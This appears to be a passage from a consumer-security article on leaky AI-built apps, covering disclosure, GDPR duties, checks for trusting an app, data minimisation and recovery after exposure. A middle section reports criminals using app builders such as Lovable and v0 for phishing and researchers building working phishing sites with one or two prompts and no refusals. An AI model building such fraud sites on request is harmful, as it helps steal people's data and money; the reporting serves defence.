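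Researchers who find an exposed app can make it easier or harder for its owner to respond. According to index.vn, three of the companies in the Red Access survey complained that the firm hadn't given them enough information or time, although they didn't deny that the apps were public. A useful report includes the app's exact address and lists the data a stranger can read. Researchers often give software makers about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. That is far too long for an open app full of medical records, because its owner can close it in a minute. But the owner has to hear about it first, and many small apps give no contact details.

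### When the platform and the owner each point to the other

A researcher who can't find an app's owner will usually write to the platform, which may answer that the app is the customer's responsibility, as Lovable did after Palmer's finding. The owner, who could fix the fault, doesn't know about it and assumes that the platform takes care of security. Reports about the exposed education app and the readable Lovable conversations both stalled before they reached anyone who could act.

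Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that processes data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. An app-building platform that hosts the app's database would therefore have trouble justifying closing a researcher's report of a breach without telling the app's owner, whatever its terms say about who secures the app. The platform's duty is less clear when the database is in the owner's separate Supabase account, because the platform may not be processing that data. Supabase may also never see a report sent only to the platform. Researchers should write to every company involved, and owners should check that each account lists an address they read.

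The owner's 72-hour deadline for reporting to the regulator keeps running whatever the platform does. The question of who caused the fault can wait until the data is no longer exposed and the owner has filed the report.

### Fines and lawsuits

The main news reports on the Red Access, Claroc, Crissy Field and Moltbook findings mention no fine or lawsuit over the exposed apps. This is weak evidence that there were none, because investigations can take years and a regulator's letter to a small clinic rarely makes the news.

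Cases involving older software show what an owner could face. Tea's users are suing over its leaked images and messages. Finland's data protection authority fined the already bankrupt Vastaamo €608,000 in December 2021, partly for failing to report its breach on time. Failing to notify can by itself bring a GDPR fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a small clinic would normally pay far less.

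## Deciding whether to trust an app with your own data

People have the most control over their data before they sign up for an app. If the app exposes their data, strangers may have had it for years by the time a regulator fines the owner. Suppose the woman recovering from knee surgery gets a text message with a link to the clinic's new booking app. She can't see the code and usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. That matters less than it seems because, as WeLiveSecurity points out, vibe-coding alone doesn't make an app dangerous.

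### Five questions she can answer from outside

| Question | How to check | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the app, and where? | Find a legal name and postal address, then look for the same organisation in an official register or on an old letter | The contact details appear nowhere except in the app |
| Does the data fit the purpose? | For each field, ask what would go wrong if it stayed blank | A booking form that demands an ID scan |
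| Does the privacy policy have a real contact? | Write to it and ask how long the operator keeps the data | No answer after a week, or a policy that names another company |
| Do sign-in and deletion work? | Open an account with invented details, try a wrong password, delete the account and try to sign in again | The wrong password works, or the deleted account still opens |
| How long has the app existed? | Look up when somebody registered the address, and search for older reviews | A bank or shop whose address is a week old |

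She should stay inside her own test account, because trying to open another patient's booking may be illegal even if she means well.

A privacy policy is weak evidence by itself, since an AI can write one in seconds. A sensible reply from a person is better evidence. The deletion test is also limited, because a "delete" button may only hide the account. Tea's users had reason to think the company had deleted their selfies, but it hadn't.

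Consumers can check an app's age with a free public lookup that the FTC points to, which usually shows when someone registered a web address. New addresses deserve suspicion partly because security filters haven't caught up with them. *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks* (Talampas, 2026) describes 29 fake banking sites on disposable addresses, most of which had little or no record in reputation databases when they first appeared.

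The lookup doesn't work for an app hosted on its app builder's own address, because it shows when the builder registered that address, possibly years before anyone made the app. Automated detectors have a similar problem. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) compared phishing sites with harmless ones, on free hosting services and elsewhere, and found that many apparent warning signs in the addresses and security certificates reflected the hosting service, whether or not the site was fraudulent.

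The clinic's real app would look suspicious because it is new, has no reviews, and probably uses an app builder's web address. The patient can check by phoning the clinic on the number from an old appointment letter and asking whether it sent the link.

These questions are useful for identifying dishonest or careless operators, but they can't reveal a faulty database rule. In the fictional clinic exposure, a patient who asked all five questions in February would have got good answers while strangers could read her appointments. Her only protection against that kind of fault would have been to give the app less information.

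### Signs that prove little

**Polished design** costs very little. *A $25 template helped scammers build hundreds of phantom bank domains* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a network of websites for nonexistent banks supported romance scams and other frauds.

Fraudulent sites can use contact details and business listings to look legitimate. Ahmed (2026) reports in *29 Fake Bank Sites Caught Using the Same Contact Details* that Talampas's 29 fake banks shared the same support contacts, routing numbers and listings. A phone number on a site is therefore not evidence that the business is real unless it also appears somewhere the site's owner doesn't control. Award badges and security logos also need outside confirmation, and the U.S. Army's guidance on fraudulent websites advises asking the organisation that supposedly issued the badge.

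**A padlock in the browser** means that outsiders can't read what a visitor sends to the site. It doesn't show whether the site's owner is honest. *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 people, found that 89% misunderstood the icon. Bitdefender reported in 2023 that most phishing sites (fake sites that trick people into handing over passwords or payment details) had the padlock too, and that Chrome was replacing it with a neutral settings icon.

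According to Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026), 95.2% of the phishing attempts the security company blocked in 2025 used encrypted connections, which browsers have traditionally marked with a padlock. If one in ten links in a person's messages is fraudulent, and 95.2% of the fraudulent sites and all of the genuine ones have a padlock, seeing it lowers the chance of fraud only from 10% to about 9.6%. A missing padlock is still a good reason to leave the site.

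**An app-store listing** shows that an app passed the store's review, which may not examine how the operator stores data. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* describes a public list of 198 iPhone apps, 196 of which exposed user data. The list collects apps that expose data, so it can't show how common they are, and nobody knows how many were written by AI. The worst was a chatbot app that exposed more than 406 million records from over 18 million users. *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here's How to Stop It* (Volvoikar, 2026) adds that the records included complete chat histories.

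An app's popularity is weak evidence that it will protect your data. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* covers a study of 444 App Store apps with built-in language models. About 64% exposed keys or other credentials that still worked when the researchers tested them, and one of these apps had more than 2.3 million ratings. Such keys often give access to the developer's AI account rather than users' records, so 64% is not the share of apps that leaked user data. But an app can have millions of users and a store's approval and still contain a basic security mistake.

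Looking more carefully at a website isn't a reliable way to tell whether it's fake. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) showed people websites and asked them to pick out the fakes. Participants caught only 53% of them. They spent most of their time looking at the page's content, but those who looked longer at the browser's own controls, such as the address bar, did better. The study is old, and fake sites have become more convincing since.

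### Apps built to steal

Phishing sites are built to steal data. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, the Red Access survey found fake Bank of America, FedEx, Costco, Trader Joe's and McDonald's sites that had apparently been built with Lovable and were hosted on Lovable's domain.

Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, a security company's report from August 2025, describes how one of these frauds worked. In June 2025 criminals sent nearly 3,500 messages posing as the delivery company UPS. The links led to a copy of the UPS site, hosted by Lovable, that collected personal information, card details and the code the victim received by text message. Banks use these codes to confirm a payment or sign-in, so a victim who entered one could let the criminals past that check. The site sent everything it collected to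 a channel on the messaging service Telegram. Any other Lovable user could copy and rebrand the project behind the site, because projects on free accounts were open to copying at the time.

Beginning in February 2025, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email each month. Its researchers built working phishing sites on Lovable with one or two prompts and no refusals, while ChatGPT refused when they asked about a similar project.

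Lovable removed the copied UPS project and, in the same week it received Proofpoint's report, took down a group of hundreds of phishing sites. It said that in July 2025 it had added daily scans of published projects and checks that try to stop malicious sites while users are still describing them. Red Access still found the fake bank and delivery sites in 2026, and Lovable told Axios that it had begun reviewing and removing them. The safeguards may still stop most attempts, since an outside survey can count only the sites that got through, but a daily scan can miss a site that does its damage within hours.

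Anyone can report such a site. Lovable takes reports by email to its abuse team, asks for the site's address, a description and any screenshots, and promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours (*Phishing/Fraud Report*). Replit also has an abuse team. A report protects later visitors, though perhaps not for long, because scammers can quickly replace sites that are taken down (Pogorelec, 2026, *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*).

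Criminals have also used v0, a tool from the hosting company Vercel, to copy real sign-in pages (De la Hoz, 2025, *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*). Zscaler observed 413,524 AI-generated sites and flagged 37,447 of them, about 9%, as malicious. Those sites came from the company's own monitoring, so the share of all AI-built apps that are fraudulent may differ.

Strutt and Piscitello (2026) explain in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that phishers like free hosting because people and company filters trust the host's name. Customers of these services choose the first part of the address, so seeing "fedex" there doesn't prove the page belongs to FedEx. If the name just before the first single slash belongs to an app builder, the page isn't FedEx's official site, however good it looks.

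A password manager checks the page's address automatically and normally won't fill in a saved password on a phishing site, because the address doesn't match. If it doesn't fill in the password on what looks like the bank's page, the user should close the page and not type the password by hand. Passkeys are safer still, because a phone will use one only at the address it was created for. For anything involving money, it's best to ignore the link and type the organisation's address, as Military Consumer, a US government advice site, recommends.

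### What to hand over, in order of value

The most useful precaution is to withhold ID scans and health details wherever possible. The patient can leave "reason for visit" blank, or write "follow-up" and explain her knee in person. If a service asks for an ID scan, she can ask to show the document at the counter or on a video call. When a copy is unavoidable, she can cover the numbers the recipient doesn't need and write the recipient's name and the date across it, which makes the copy harder to reuse. The Dutch government's KopieID app does this. Some services reject altered copies, and she then has to decide whether to send an unaltered one or go without the service.

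The next precaution is to use a separate email address and password for the app. Thieves routinely try leaked passwords on other services. Over six months, Zscaler's decoy systems recorded attempts with 45,011 different stolen logins. A password used only for one app won't open any other account. Several email providers offer aliases, which are extra addresses that forward to the main one. If scam messages start arriving at an alias given to only one app, the user knows where the senders got the address.

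Third, she should pay through a provider such as Apple Pay or PayPal, which doesn't give her card number to the app's owner. Some banks also issue virtual card numbers that the customer can cancel separately. She should check the address of the payment page before signing in, since a fake app can have a fake PayPal button. If she has to type a card number, a credit card is better than a debit card. US law caps a cardholder's losses from unauthorised credit card charges at $50, while debit card fraud takes money straight out of the account.

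Last, she can ask the clinic what tool holds her records. This comes last only because it depends on the clinic's answer. It may matter most for patients, clients and employees, who often don't choose the software and may never see it. Brunner, the patient who discovered that a medical practice had built its own system, hadn't been told that it sent recordings of consultations to AI companies.

She could send something like this.

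> Which product stores my records, and which company hosts it? Did somebody at the practice build it? If so, has an outside professional tested it? Do you record or transcribe appointments, and which companies receive the recordings? Can you treat me without putting my notes in that system?

A receptionist may not know the answers, but somebody at the practice should. A lawyer's client can ask the same questions, and so can an employee whose manager has moved sick notes into a new app, though the employee may find it harder to refuse. In the EU, people have a legal right to ask an organisation for a copy of their data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that organisations must generally also name the actual recipients of the data if the person asks.

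### After an exposure

The law may require the operator to notify her, but she can act before the notice arrives. Her next steps depend on what data strangers could read.

| What was exposed | First step | What that won't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Change it on every account that shares it | Anything an intruder has already read |
| Card number | Ask the bank for a new card and dispute any strange charges | Scams that quote the old purchases |
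| Birth date or ID scan | Freeze credit, and ask the issuer about replacing the document | Fraud on accounts that already exist |
| Phone number or email | Distrust any message that mentions the app, and call back on a known number | The messages themselves |

She should change the shared password on her other accounts first. If the app still has the fault, a new password she sets there may leak too, so she should not use it anywhere else.

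A credit freeze stops credit bureaus from showing a person's file to new lenders, most of whom will then refuse an application in that person's name. In the US a freeze is free, but people have to request it separately from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. After an online or phone request, each bureau must apply the freeze within one business day, or lift it within an hour when the person wants a loan. In the UK, the fraud-prevention body Cifas sells a registration that prompts its members to make extra checks on applications in the person's name.

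Before requesting deletion, she should ask for a copy of everything the operator holds on her, because that copy may be her only proof of what was exposed. Under the GDPR, the operator normally has a month to respond to either request. It can refuse to delete records that the law requires it to keep, which usually include a clinic's treatment notes. HIPAA gives US patients a right to see and correct their records but no right to have them deleted. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that strangers have already made.

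A user can complain to a regulator for free, without proving that anyone misused her data. In the EU, she can complain to the data protection authority where she lives, even if the operator is in another member state. In the US, complaints about organisations covered by HIPAA go to the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights, normally within 180 days of learning of the problem. The FTC takes reports about other apps and uses them to build cases, but it doesn't resolve individual reports. Complaints are useful mainly because a regulator can demand answers that an operator wouldn't give a customer.

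She should go to the regulator's site by typing its address. Malwarebytes' *Scammers are impersonating the FBI to steal your personal data* warns of fake reporting sites that target people who have already lost money or data to fraud.

### Faces and diagnoses

Most of these remedies work because somebody, such as a bank, can cancel what leaked, which isn't possible with a face. If a stranger uses the woman's photo to pass a face check, she has to ask each organisation that uses such checks to identify her in another way, and she may not know which ones do. A replacement driving licence has a new document number, but the leaked scan of the old one still shows her face and birth date.

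The harm from a leaked diagnosis is harder still to undo, because it doesn't depend on any system accepting the data. Once an employer has read a patient's medical notes, the patient can't take that knowledge back. Some laws limit how people may use it. US health insurers, for example, can't charge more because of an existing condition, but life insurers generally can. To rely on such a law, the patient would also have to find out that somebody had used the information against them, and rejected job applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

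The risk from leaked data doesn't end after a few years, as it does with a card that expires. If a blackmailer contacts a user, she should keep the messages and go to the police. Paying wouldn't prove that the blackmailer had deleted anything.
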